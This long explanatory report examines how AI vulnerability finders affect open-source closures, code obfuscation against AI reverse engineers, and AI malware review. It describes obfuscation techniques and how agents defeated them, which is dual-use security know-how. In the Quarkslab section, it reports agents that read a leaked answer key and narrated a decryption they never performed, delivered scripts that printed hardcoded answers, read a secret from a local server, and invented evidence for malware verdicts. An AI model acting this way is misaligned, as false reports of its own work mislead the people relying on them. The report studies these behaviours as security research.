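Cal.com closed its production code in April 2026, after five years as open source, because it feared AI scanning. Pumfleet compares publishing code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". The company had also found that each new AI scanning product reported different vulnerabilities, which left it unsure what was secure.

Pumfleet's example of the danger is a 27-year-old flaw in "the BSD kernel" for which an AI wrote working exploits in hours. This seems to merge two of Anthropic's results. The 27-year-old flaw was in OpenBSD, and exploiting it crashes a machine. Mythos Preview did produce an exploit that gave an attacker full control after several hours, but it was for a 17-year-old flaw in a different system, FreeBSD. Either result supports the point that AI finds flaws in code people have been reading for decades.

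Cal.com still publishes a version for hobbyists, called Cal.diy. The company's production code now differs a good deal from that version, with major rewrites of authentication and data handling. Cal.com hopes to return to open source one day.

NHS England's broader order made every repository private by default from 11 May 2026, according to staff guidance quoted in Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*. A repository could stay public only if there was an "explicit and exceptional need" and the organisation's Engineering Board approved. Teams had until 6 May to ask for an exemption. The reason given in the guidance was that public repositories reveal design decisions and configuration details as well as code, and that models such as Mythos can draw conclusions from large amounts of such material.

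Kimmich and John, who oppose the closure, say it followed vulnerability reports that NHS England received through Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos Preview with defenders. NHS England may already have been growing less committed to open source. It had removed its open source policy pages in December 2025, according to Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* (2025), though a spokesperson called this a routine clean-up.

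Some security specialists supported the order. Saif Abed, who runs a cybersecurity consultancy, told Digital Health News that it was a sensible temporary step, but he expected NHS England to follow it with a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan to deal with it.

Three days after NHS England's order took effect, the Government Digital Service published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. The service advises departments to keep code open by default. It accepts that publishing code can "modestly" reduce an attacker's uncertainty and speed up analysis, and that AI may increase the effect. A department that wants to close some code should write a short threat model that identifies the attacker, what publication would add, and a realistic path to harm. Exceptions should be narrow and have an end date. Under NHS England's order, teams have to justify publishing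 instead.

The guidance does not mention NHS England, but a former official's blog post, *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from open source* (2026), treats it as an unusually public rebuke. According to the post, a petition against the closure had gathered over 2,000 signatures.

NHS England's restriction, which it called temporary in May, is still growing despite the guidance. Estimates of the number of closed repositories in mid-May ranged from nearly 200 to over 850, according to Kimmich and John. On 23 November, Näder of the Free Software Foundation Europe reported no sign of a reversal and said that at least 152 more repositories had disappeared from their public addresses since the start of September.

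### Reading costs and hosted services

Cal.com has a better argument for closing its code than a company that sells desktop software. Customers use its service through a website, so an attacker never gets the binary, as with Slack's server software. Attackers did best in XBOW's tests when they had both the source and the live site, and closing the source leaves them with only the live site. Losing the source cut the success rate of a short attempt by 38% in Yang and colleagues' test and by half in David and Gervais's.

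A vendor that ships its program gets less protection from keeping the source private, because an attacker can still decompile the program and test ideas against it, as the Windows results show. No public test seems to measure how much the source code would help an attacker who already has the binary.

Having the source can double the chance that a single cheap attempt on a hosted service succeeds, so "modestly" looks like an understatement in that case. The Government Digital Service gives no figure, and bases its account of what drives risk on "user research". Its view is more convincing over a longer period, because an attacker can make many attempts by several routes, and closing a repository doesn't fix a badly configured server or a weak password.

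Closing the source code does not hide the open-source components inside the service either. In *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026), the FSFE says attackers can still analyse dependencies, interfaces and deployed systems.

The owner of a closed hosted service also has an advantage that an open project lacks, because it can run AI on the source and the live site together while outsiders have only the site. XBOW tried Mythos Preview on its own private source and found several weaknesses it wanted to fix, though none of them terrible. An owner that does this regularly and fixes what it finds may stay ahead of attackers who use similar models, but otherwise the advantage is worth nothing. The Government Digital Service warns that a private repository can make fixing weaknesses feel less urgent.

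Hiding the repairs has a further benefit. Carlini and colleagues describe a patch as a roadmap to the bug it fixes, because it shows an attacker where to look on machines that have not installed it. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws and asked it to choose the ones that looked exploitable. It chose 40 and wrote working attacks for more than half of those.

An open-source project usually publishes its fixes as readable source code, and some users take months to install them. A company that runs the only copy of a program can fix it without showing anyone the change. Vendors that ship updates to customers gain much less from secrecy, because an attacker can compare the old binary with the new one to find what was fixed.

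### Copies already taken

Neither Cal.com nor NHS England can take back code it has already published. Kimmich and John report that independent researchers had archived the affected NHS code by mid-May, and an attacker could have done the same. An organisation that closes its code therefore protects only what it writes afterwards, including any rewrites of older code.

Old copies of source code often go out of date slowly. The flaws Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, FreeBSD and the video software FFmpeg were 27, 17 and 16 years old. Pumfleet's example is therefore partly an argument against closing source code, because a ten-year-old copy of OpenBSD would have contained the same bug. Cal.com can reply that it has rewritten the parts an attacker would most want to read. NHS England has not publicly made a similar case for its own services.

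Kimmich and John also argue that any advantage from closing source code in response to one restricted model will be short-lived, because models with similar abilities will soon be available to everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the leading downloadable models were four to five months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

This is a good objection to a permanent policy based on a temporary gap. It is weaker against an organisation that wants a few months to repair its code before more attackers can search it. That organisation would have to use the time for repairs, and might find it hard to reopen the code afterwards. The Government Digital Service calls closure a possible "one-way door", because private code drifts from the public version and becomes harder to publish safely. Cal.com's code had already drifted by the time of its announcement.

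### Outside readers

Public code can have many auditors, and each flaw report helps everyone who uses that code. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects, and Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, which the company was reporting to open-source maintainers and closed-source vendors. Pumfleet complains that every scanner finds something different, but that is also a reason to have more auditors. If the tools disagree that much, the scanners one company chooses will probably miss flaws that an attacker's tools find.

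The most serious objection to relying on outside auditors is that finding flaws does not repair them. When Anthropic published its account, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Anthropic was sending reports slowly, with human checks, to avoid flooding the maintainers. Attackers have no reason to wait, and can search the same public code while a small team works through its backlog.

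The Government Digital Service answers that a team unable to keep up should get more staff or retire the system, and that making the code private is no substitute. This is sensible long-term advice, but it is less useful to a team that has 300 unfixed reports today. Such a team might reasonably close its code for a short period with a published end date. The guidance leaves little room for this because it allows exceptions only for code that is already well maintained.

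Closing a repository probably keeps out honest reviewers more effectively than it does attackers. Anyone may read public code, but probing a live health service without permission can be illegal, so careful researchers will not do it, while attackers will. After a closure, honest researchers have to work from an ageing copy of the code or ask for access.

The balance also differs between repositories, which is a reason to doubt an order that covers all of them. Some of the withdrawn NHS repositories contain documentation and data exchange standards, which would probably help an attacker very little. Without the statistical code, outsiders lose the most direct way to check how NHS England arrived at a published figure.

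## Code obfuscation against AI reverse engineers

A vendor that has to ship its program can obfuscate it first, but published tests have produced conflicting results on how well this works against AI. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved none of the seven most heavily protected programs in its test, while Quarkslab found that agents got around every protection it tested. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each test allowed the AI to do.

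### The main techniques

*Renaming* replaces meaningful names with meaningless ones. It matters most in languages such as Java and Python, whose programs often ship with many of their original names.

*Control-flow flattening* breaks a function into steps and puts them all inside one loop, which consults a number to decide which step to run next. Here is the cancellation function from the previous section after renaming and flattening:

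```c
int a(int b, int c) {
    int s = 4;
    while (1) {
        switch (s) {
            case 1: return 0;
            case 4: s = c ? 1 : 7; break;
            case 7: return b < 14;
        }
    }
}
```

This is still easy to follow with three steps but much harder with several hundred, because the layout of the code no longer shows the order in which the steps run.

An *opaque predicate* is a condition whose outcome the author knows in advance but a reader has to work out. For example, n(n + 1) is even for any whole number n. The author can add a test for whether this product is even, put the real code in the branch that runs when it is, and fill the other branch with plausible code that never runs. Some tools call the result *bogus control flow*.

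*Mixed Boolean arithmetic* replaces simple sums with longer expressions that mix ordinary arithmetic with operations on binary digits. One standard identity is

x + y = (x XOR y) + 2 × (x AND y)

XOR adds each pair of binary digits without carrying, and AND marks the places that produce a carry. Adding the XOR to twice the AND therefore gives the ordinary sum, so 13 + 7 can be written as 10 + 2 × 5 = 20. An obfuscation tool can apply such identities repeatedly until a single addition fills a page.

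In *virtualization*, the obfuscator translates a function into instructions that no real processor has and ships an interpreter to run them. A decompiler then shows the interpreter, while the function itself looks like a block of data. In a related technique, just-in-time obfuscation, the program stores a function in disguised form and generates the real machine instructions only at run time.

*Run-time checks* look for signs that someone is studying the program as it runs, such as a debugger or an emulator (software that imitates another machine). If the program finds any, it can stop or misbehave.

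*Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (Feng and Saha, 2025) describes several of these techniques as simple on their own but much more work to analyse in combination.

### Potency, resilience, cost and stealth

In *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (1997) and a 1998 follow-up, the computer scientists Collberg, Thomborson and Low set out criteria that researchers still use to judge such techniques. *Potency* is how much harder a technique makes the program for a human to understand. *Resilience* is how well it withstands an automatic tool, counting both the effort to build the tool and the time it takes to run. *Cost* is the extra time and memory the program needs. *Stealth* is how well the altered code blends in with the code around it.

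Renaming adds almost no overhead, and no tool can reverse it with certainty because the original names are gone. Virtualization is more potent but can greatly slow a function, so vendors tend to keep it for their most sensitive code. It is also not very stealthy, since an experienced reader can usually recognise an interpreter.

AI agents make potency and resilience harder to separate. In 1997 a person read the code, and a programmer might spend weeks writing a tool to undo one kind of obfuscation. An agent can read the code like a person and write a tool for that particular program in the same session. Techniques that were resilient mainly because nobody had bothered to build such a tool have therefore lost much of their resilience.

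### Elastic's password program

Elastic's products include malware detection, so its researchers usually want to read other people's obfuscated programs. In April 2026 they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a small program that checks a password. The program derives four keys from a starting number, uses them to scramble whatever the user types, and compares the result with eight stored bytes. The password isn't in the file, so the model had to work out the scrambling and reverse it.

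The model had a professional decompiler and could write and run scripts, but could not run the program. Another copy of Claude supervised the attempts and could grant more time or stop an attempt that seemed stuck. Each attempt could earn up to six points for identifying the algorithm, recovering the password and explaining the details.

The researchers used Tigress, an academic obfuscator, to make 21 protected versions, and kept one unprotected version as a control. Two attempts hung for technical reasons, leaving 20 with scores.

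| Protection | Scored | Solved | Cost of each success | Cost of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | $0.43 | – |
| One technique | 6 | 4 | $0.47 to $6.00 | $5.90 to over $6 |
| Two techniques | 6 | 3 | $1.08 to $3.85 | over $3 to over $5 |
| Heaviest layering | 7 | 0 | – | over $2 to over $6 |

The model solved 8 of the 20 versions, including 7 of the 19 protected ones. The eight successes cost an average of about $2.03, based on the costs Elastic Security Labs lists for individual attempts, though its text gives $2.39. Failures cost at least $4.43 on average.

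Flattening alone raised the price from $0.43 to $1.27, and mixed Boolean arithmetic alone barely changed it. Virtualization alone raised the price to $6.00 and the time from two minutes to 25. The model failed to find the password in both versions that used only just-in-time obfuscation. It still recognised the machinery around the hidden code in these versions and missed only the constants it needed.

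The failures are less decisive than the table suggests. The supervising copy stopped 10 of the 12 failed attempts, so they mostly show what the model could not do within about $2 to $6. On the version with one interpreter running inside another, the model spent most of its budget working out how the outer interpreter operated. The researchers thought it might finish with more money and a little guidance.

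Cheaper tools might also take over part of that work. *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* (2026) describes a small, specially trained model that labels the parts of such an interpreter with 99.8% accuracy. An analyst has to label these parts before working out what the hidden function does.

The team then rebuilt six of the protected versions that Claude had solved, using the most aggressive settings. Claude solved all six again. The total cost rose by half, from $14.14 to $21.24. One version rose from $1.47 to $6.60, making it the most expensive of the rebuilt six, while the virtualized version fell from $6.00 to $5.07. Each figure comes from a single attempt, and costs evidently vary quite a bit between attempts.

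### Agents that can run the code

Quarkslab, a company that designs software protections, gave its agents more freedom. It ran Claude Code, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6 and later with Claude Opus 5, and asked it to recover hidden text from programs with increasing amounts of protection. The programs were built for a different type of processor from the one in the test machine, so the agent could not run them directly, but it could use emulators and debuggers to run all or part of a program.

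The agents took nearly the same approach every time. They located the encrypted text and the routine that decoded it, copied that routine into a script, ran it and read the output. When copying looked too difficult, they ran the original code in an emulator. They had little reason to untangle the control flow, since they could run the decoder without understanding it.

Quarkslab concludes that obfuscation is not broken, because it never caught an agent defeating a protection and nothing it supplied "was ever deobfuscated". This seems too generous to obfuscation. In one session the agent did carry out a small deobfuscation. It copied out a long mixed Boolean-arithmetic expression, found that the result did not depend on the variable in it, and read off the secret. More importantly, a vendor that wanted to hide the text has failed once the attacker has it, even if the rest of the program remains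 obfuscated. The conclusion is more reasonable for a vendor that wants to hide how an algorithm works, because running the algorithm does not explain it.

Quarkslab did not publish a success rate, and one would be hard to calculate because the agents sometimes claimed work they had not done. In one test, the folder contained the answer key by mistake, and the agent found it, returned the right text, and wrote a fluent account of a decryption it had never performed. In several sessions, the agent delivered a script that supposedly emulated the program but only printed a hardcoded answer. In a separate test with an Android app, the agent had to work out how the app proved its identity to a server. After repeated failures, it noticed the server was running on the same machine and read the secret from there.

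The agents also trusted misleading clues. One assumed that "sh2" in a filename referred to a 1990s Hitachi processor and searched for that processor's instructions, but "sh2" was Quarkslab's abbreviation for the second version of its string hider. Others mistook protective code for malware. The agents' reports sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong. This is a smaller problem for someone stealing a password, who can test whether it works, than for someone who needs to know that a program contains nothing harmful.

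In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues at the security company Ricerca Security report success rates for agents that could run the code. To inform the design of protections, they collected 24 puzzles from 2025 hacking contests, each a program with a secret to recover, and gave every agent up to three attempts per puzzle.

Of the 24 puzzles, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved 19, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 solved 15, and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 14. Four puzzles had no protection. Of the other 20, the agents solved between 10 and 15, depending on the agent and whether it had a decompiler. In total, 21 puzzles were solved by at least one agent. Eight puzzles used virtualization, and agents solved six of those by writing their own emulator or disassembler for the invented instructions.

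Removing the decompiler made little difference. Codex still solved 14, and Claude Code went up to 17. In one case, the decompiler's output hid details the agent needed.

Puzzles that few human teams solved were generally hard for the agents too. However, only 2.1% of teams solved a program that concealed a pipe-laying puzzle, while every agent did, perhaps because such puzzles are common in training data. For another program, 3.5% of teams solved it but no agent did. It used an altered version of some open-source software. The human solvers looked up the original to see what had changed, while the agents assumed that the software worked in the standard way. Contest teams can often use AI, so these are not purely human scores.

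### Models that get one look

Obfuscation looks much stronger in tests that give a model a piece of code and accept only one answer. Promon, which sells protection for mobile apps, wrote 200 short C programs and obfuscated them with flattening, bogus control flow and longer instruction sequences in place of simple ones. Ten models had to rewrite the obfuscated programs as clean C without using tools. A rewrite succeeded only if it compiled and gave exactly the same outputs as the original on test inputs.

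The models succeeded 8.5% of the time on average when programs were protected with all three techniques and the models saw only machine instructions for phone processors, compared with 63.7% for unprotected programs. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, succeeding 24% of the time, or 50% when given a decompiler's output instead. GPT-4o's rates were 2% and 10%, respectively. Success rates were about 2.4 times higher on instructions for desktop processors, which Promon attributes to the larger amount of desktop code in the models' training data.

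The 8.5% figure applies to an attacker who asks a model once and doesn't check the answer. Promon points out that the models also garbled many unprotected functions, and argues that an attacker with a large program could not easily tell the good rewrites from the bad. But Promon told them apart by running both versions on the same inputs, and an agent that can run the program could do the same and keep trying until the outputs match.

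*Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) warned in April that agents were likely to fail on obfuscated programs. It cited earlier work in which flattening and bogus control flow each cut the success rate of decompilation by over 70%. That month, Elastic's agent solved a flattened program for $1.27, though the program was very small.

Some studies do not directly measure whether deobfuscation succeeded. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested older models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on a very large collection of protected programs. Its main score for preserved meaning is the similarity between the model's rewrite and the original program. Programs with bogus control flow score 71% before any model rewrites them, and programs with substituted instructions score 86%. DeepSeek-R1's rewrites scored slightly lower, at 69% and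 82%, even though they were simpler and easier to read by the study's other measures. A score of 70% therefore does not mean that a model recovered 70% of the original program.

### Renaming and misleading names

Renaming alone does little against capable models. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* had models translate short functions into Python and tested the translations by running them. The protection was light, mostly renaming, stripped formatting and dead code. GPT-4.1 translated 92.9% of the original functions correctly and 90.0% of the protected ones, while Qwen3-Coder-30B went from 88.3% to 90.5%. Six of the seven models were less accurate when asked to clean up the code before translating it.

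The original names are much harder to recover. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026), in *More Context, Mixed Results*, tested models from the Qwen, OLMo and DeepSeek families on 51 Java projects. The models' best score for identifying which names an obfuscator had replaced was 91.56%, where 100% means no misses or false alarms. But they recovered the exact original name at most 16.42% of the time.

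Exact recovery is a strict test of usefulness. In one example, the original code called getURL and the model suggested getResource, which would help a reader nearly as much. A vendor that relies on renaming loses most of its protection if an attacker can recover sensible substitutes for the original names, although an original name might have contained a clue that no model could guess.

Misleading names can hinder a model more than meaningless ones. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared seven small models with 50 computer science students who had predicted the output of 20 short functions. The strongest model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 64% with either the original or meaningless names, but 52% with misleading ones. The students scored 40% on the original code and 38% with misleading names. Control-flow flattening combined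 with renaming lowered the model's score to 56% and the students' to 31%.

The models that Le and colleagues tested have at most 8 billion parameters, so their exact scores are weak evidence of how current leading models would perform. The weakness may persist in newer models, though, since suggestive names also misled the much larger models in Quarkslab's trials.

### Protection aimed at the model

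Older obfuscation techniques make code complicated for any reader, while newer ones target the behaviour of language models. *Acoda* (Rao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that selects from eight kinds of rewriting meant to make a model refuse to analyse a program, misread it, or stop partway through. The paper tests the system on 100 short Python programs that the models had to deobfuscate.

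Their main measure adds the share of refusals to the share of tests that the model's output failed. The total was 50%, 95% and 98% on three small models that the researchers used to tune the system. It reached at most about 70% on seven others, and the larger ones were mostly less affected. GPT-4o refused over 40% of the time. In one example, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 identified planted code as irrelevant and removed it.

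A refusal is weak protection, because an attacker can switch to a model that does not refuse. GPT-4o is also an old model, and Rao and colleagues tested no model close to the current best. Elastic Security Labs tried hiding instructions to an AI reader inside compiled programs, and none of its attempts worked on Claude Opus 4.6.

Elastic had more success when it asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write protections against itself. After each attempt, the researchers studied how a fresh copy of the model had broken the protection, then had the weakness repaired. In a one-week project, they produced three protections that the model could not break in final attempts that cost between about $5 and $10. The model had broken an earlier version of one of them in under 12 minutes, for $2.56.

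These results show that protection can be cheap to develop too. But the researchers tuned it to one model that could not run the programs. They expect one of the three to weaken once agents can run programs, and they doubt another would delay a skilled person for five minutes. Any protection tuned to today's models may also fail later, because even if the vendor improves the next release, an attacker can keep the old copy and try again with next year's model.

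### Why the results differ

The table compares the main tests on protected code. The models in them are no longer the strongest available. The newest model tested is Claude Opus 5, and no test includes GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Models | What the AI could do | Result on protected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic Security Labs | Claude Opus 4.6 | Decompile and write scripts, but not run the program | Solved 7 of 19 versions |
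| Quarkslab | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 | Decode, emulate and debug | Recovered hidden text, no rate published |
| Nishizaka and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro | Run the program and use many tools | Solved 10 to 15 of 20 puzzles |
| Promon | Ten, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Read once and answer | 8.5% average on phone code with all three techniques |
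| Rao and colleagues | Seven, including GPT-4o | Read source code and answer | Refusals and failed tests together up to about 70% |

Whether the agent can run the program probably makes the largest difference. One of Elastic's custom programs runs in about 55 milliseconds, but when the agent couldn't run it, it spent up to $9.67 trying to reproduce the calculation and still failed. An attacker who has the program can normally run it, so tests that forbid running it underestimate what attackers can do. Such tests are more relevant to a service that scans files in bulk, which may not have time to run each one.

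Even without obfuscation, performance depends on the model and its tools. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same two small programs that 48 human analysts had already studied, and scored everyone out of seven. All of them could use a decompiler but could not run the programs. On the first program, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 2.2 and GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8. Gemma 4 31B, a model small enough for a single graphics processor, averaged 3.2 when it had to fetch the code piece by piece. Its score rose to 6.8 when it was given the entire decompiled program.

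The ten best human analysts averaged 6.7 on that program and 5.5 on the other. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within a point of them on both and worked four to seven times faster. In April, *CREBench* (2026) reported that experts scored 92 out of 100 on cryptographic programs, while the best of eight models scored 64. The tasks differ, so comparing the two results does not directly measure progress, but a test only a few months old can already be a poor guide to the AI capabilities available to an attacker.

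Time budgets also explain some of the gap. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro took 253 minutes to solve one contest puzzle that all the other agents had given up on. Elastic's agent took 19 to 28 minutes for each successful attempt on a virtualized program, and the supervising copy stopped most of the unsuccessful attempts before they finished.

### What a reading budget buys

A reader with $10,000 could analyze about 23,000 programs like Elastic's at $0.43 each, the price for the unprotected version, or about 1,500 at $6.60 each, the price for the most expensive version that the model solved.

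Failed attempts further reduce the number of successes a budget buys. If an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, a budget B yields about pB/c successes. Attempts on Elastic's 19 protected versions cost at least $3.63 per attempt, and the model solved 7 of the 19. At those rates, $10,000 buys at most about 2,750 attempts and 1,000 successes.

The difference between $0.43 and $6.60 hardly matters to an attacker interested in one program, but it does matter to someone searching thousands of programs for an easy target. Cheaper models would weaken even this protection.

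Elastic's success rate does not measure how often obfuscation works in general, because all 20 versions contain the same tiny program and the researchers chose how many to protect heavily. If they had made seven more heavily layered versions and the model had failed on those too, its success rate would have fallen from 40% to 30% without any change in its ability. Real products contain far more code, so they take more work to read even without obfuscation. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that between 1.9% and 39.1%, depending on the group, were too long to fit in a model's working memory of a million tokens (short chunks of text). However, an attacker may need to understand only one function in a large product.

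Anyone else who lacks the source code faces the same costs. An app store checking 23,000 programs of this size would pay about $10,000 if none were protected, and about $150,000 if each cost as much to check as the $6.60 version. The store could not skip the expensive programs, as an attacker can.

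## What obfuscated software costs its reviewers

An app store has to review even programs that take a lot of work to read, unless it refuses to accept them. Google and Mozilla, which run the extension stores for Chrome and Firefox, both reject obfuscated code. Most other reviewers can't do this. A malware analyst has to work on whatever file arrives, and a company checking a supplier's program can ask for the source code but may not get it.

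### Store rules on obfuscated code

Google announced its ban on obfuscated code in Chrome extensions on 1 October 2018. The Chromium Blog post *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by default* (2018) reported that over 70% of the malicious and policy-violating extensions Google blocked contained obfuscated code, and that such code made reviews much more complicated. New extensions had to comply immediately, and existing ones had until early January. Google still allowed *minification*, which shrinks a file by removing spaces and comments, shortening names and merging files.

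The 70% figure is the share of blocked extensions that contained obfuscated code. Google did not say how many legitimate extensions did, so we can't work out what share of obfuscated extensions were harmful. Suppose a store receives 10,000 extensions and 1% are malicious. If 70% of the malicious ones and 10% of the harmless ones are obfuscated, a ban would block 70 malicious extensions and 990 harmless ones. Obfuscation would then be poor evidence of malice, and the better argument for the ban would be that obfuscated code takes more work to review. Developers of harmless extensions could also resubmit them with readable code.

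The ban is still in force. For extensions that use Manifest V3, Chrome's newer extension format, Google's *Program Policies* also require that reviewers can easily work out everything an extension does from its submitted code. These extensions may fetch data from a server but, with narrow exceptions, not program logic. Google may reject an extension because reviewers cannot determine its full functionality, even if they find nothing harmful.

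Mozilla's *Add-on Policies* ban obfuscated code too, even in add-ons distributed outside its store. Developers may submit minified or machine-generated code, but must include the original source and build instructions. According to Mozilla's *Source code submission*, a reviewer builds the add-on from that source, and the result must exactly match the submitted add-on. Otherwise a malware author could supply clean source alongside an add-on that contains a backdoor. The build tools must be open source and run on the reviewer's own computer. Only a small group of reviewers can see the source, and Mozilla does not redistribute it.

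Both stores therefore allow developers to shorten names but not to use heavier techniques such as control-flow flattening. This seems sensible, since renaming alone did little to stop capable models in the tests above. But reviewers can still misapply the rules. In 2024, Mozilla told Raymond Hill that his content blocker uBlock Origin Lite contained minified or machine-generated code, among other violations. Hill disputed the findings, and gHacks sided with him in *Mozilla's massive lapse in judgement causes clash with uBlock Origin developer* (2024).

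### Missed malware and false alarms

Obfuscation can make a reviewer approve harmful code or reject harmless code. *CASHEWS* (2026), which presents a tool that prepares code for AI malware scanners, gives a recent example of the first risk. On 4 June 2026, attackers compromised several previously harmless software packages, including one with over 100,000 weekly downloads. The obfuscated harmful code was in a 4.5 MB file, far too large for many language models to take in at once. Scanners often skip files this large. Even when a file fits, some AI providers charge higher rates for very long inputs.

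Older scanners that look for suspicious patterns in a program's text also perform poorly on obfuscated code. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that one such scanner, OSSGadget, correctly classified only 50.95% of obfuscated Python packages. Its accuracy rose to 90.51% when the researchers gave it information about the sequences of actions typical of malicious packages. These sequences survive renaming and control-flow changes because the program still has to carry out the same actions to do its damage.

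Harmless code can trigger an alarm because it shares features with malware. *CASHEWS* cites earlier research in which AI scanners consistently flagged obfuscated code that only printed "Hello, World!".

Quarkslab's agents made a more elaborate version of this mistake. The firm's test programs were harmless, but some had run-time checks for debuggers and emulators. These checks read and write files, probe permissions and raise signals, which can look malicious out of context. Quarkslab also disguises the checks, which makes them look worse. The agents compared the protected program to spyware and to command-and-control malware, which takes orders from an attacker's server. One reported finding a "reconnaissance and network beaconing backdoor". Once an agent had settled on such an explanation, it kept to it for the rest of its analysis and sometimes invented evidence for it.

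Quarkslab did not publish how often this happened, and it had asked the agents to recover hidden text rather than decide whether the programs were safe. A scanner built to detect malware might do better. But a customer who asks a general-purpose agent to review a supplier's protected program could easily get a report like these.

Companies also mistake harmless obfuscated code for malicious code. In February 2025, Microsoft removed Material Theme, an extension with nearly 4 million installations that changes the appearance of the code editor VS Code. It also uninstalled the theme from users' machines and banned its developer, Mattia Astorino. Outside researchers had reported malicious code in it, and Microsoft's security staff had agreed. SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious* reports that the official reasons included "heavily obfuscated code". Astorino said the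 problem was an outdated component, and complained that Microsoft had never asked to see the source code. Two weeks later, Microsoft restored the theme and apologised.

Microsoft now advises developers to avoid obfuscation. Its *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025) says that clean code is much less likely to trigger a false alarm and that obfuscation can slow down a review. It also reports that Microsoft had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code so far that year and removed 110.

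### Recovering hidden text in JavaScript

*CASCADE* (Jiang, Kovuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that automates part of the work of undoing obfuscation. It targets Obfuscator.IO, the JavaScript obfuscator that malware developers use most. Obfuscator.IO moves pieces of text out of the code and into a shuffled table, then replaces each one with an expression that looks it up. The moved text includes the names of the browser features that the code uses, so a reviewer may no longer see at a glance that an extension reads cookies.

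CASCADE reverses this in three steps:

1. Google's Gemini model finds the functions that store, shuffle and look up the text.
2. The system runs those functions in an isolated environment to get the original text.
3. A tool based on compiler technology puts the text back where it belongs and simplifies the code around it.

Gemini does not rewrite the program itself, because a small mistake could change what the code appears to do. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to deobfuscate a program that printed "world hello", it answered "hello world", even though its chain of thought had the correct order.

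To test CASCADE, the researchers obfuscated about 3,000 JavaScript files at each of four settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster and cheaper model, gave an answer for 99.28% of the files, and 99.56% of those answers were correct. In a test of text recovery, CASCADE succeeded on 98.93% of files. It restored an average of 945 pieces of text per file and took 2.3 seconds.

Success in the recovery test meant only that the system finished within 60 seconds without crashing, so the 98.93% success rate does not show that all the recovered text was correct. The test files were also ordinary programs, not malware. File size remained a problem. The strongest setting increased the median file from 2.2 KB to 125.8 KB, and most of the files Gemini failed to answer for were too long for it.

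Google uses CASCADE to scan millions of files a day. A simple filter first picks out the files that Obfuscator.IO produced, so most files never reach Gemini. This approach works well for bulk review of a popular obfuscator's output, because Google can use one tool on all of it. CASCADE does not yet handle other obfuscators. It also does not untangle control flow, so a reviewer may learn that an extension can read cookies but not when it does so.

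Recovered names can also mislead an AI reviewer. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 two small programs in which some original names were deliberately wrong. The model corrected such names when the code was readable, but kept wrong names in all 13 baseline runs when it had to deobfuscate the code first. It often described the calculation correctly in a comment beside the wrong names.

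Telling the model to check the names made no difference in 12 further runs. Asking it to write a fresh implementation instead reduced the problem to at most 20% of runs on one program and eliminated it on the other. The experiment used only two programs and almost entirely one model, but it suggests that reviewers should check what the code does before relying on a tidy reconstruction.

### Judging compiled programs with Project Ire

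After recovering a program's text or structure, a reviewer must still decide whether the program is harmful. Microsoft's Project Ire agent tries to do both for compiled programs. In its August 2025 tests, it caught 83% of malicious Windows drivers but only 26% of the malicious files in a harder set of nearly 4,000. It wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless drivers and 4% of the harmless files in the harder set.

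Microsoft also reports that 89% of the files Ire flagged in the harder test were malicious. Together, these rates imply that slightly more than half of the files were malicious, and that Ire missed roughly 1,600 of them while raising about 70 false alarms. Ire is useful to an analyst with a backlog because most of its alarms are real, but a company could not treat a file as safe just because Ire had not flagged it.

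Unlike Quarkslab's agents, Ire has a separate tool that checks the claims in its report against the evidence it logged and against statements from human experts. In one case, Ire described a function in a program as a defence against debugging, and the tool marked the claim as unsupported. The program was malicious, since it shut down antivirus software, but a similar unsupported claim about a harmless program could have led to a false alarm.

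Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a more recent case, a backdoor that most antivirus products missed. Only one of 72 security products on VirusTotal flagged it on 28 May 2026, and seven of 70 did a week later. Ire identified the file as malicious in a single run, using only decompiler-based tools and no information about its origin.

The file contained a function whose name suggested that it dealt with a network driver, but it actually made the program start when the user logged in. Ire noted the suspicious name but did not claim that the program intercepted network traffic. Microsoft warns that such suggestive text can steer an AI's verdict. Microsoft chose this file because it behaved like malware that another company had already described, so the case shows that Ire can succeed but not how often.

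As of August 2026, Microsoft's *Project Ire* page still quoted the 2025 results for drivers. It said the system would become part of Microsoft's Defender security software as a tool called Binary Analyzer. Newer models may well do better on the hard files, but the page gave no newer rate for them.

### Private source submission

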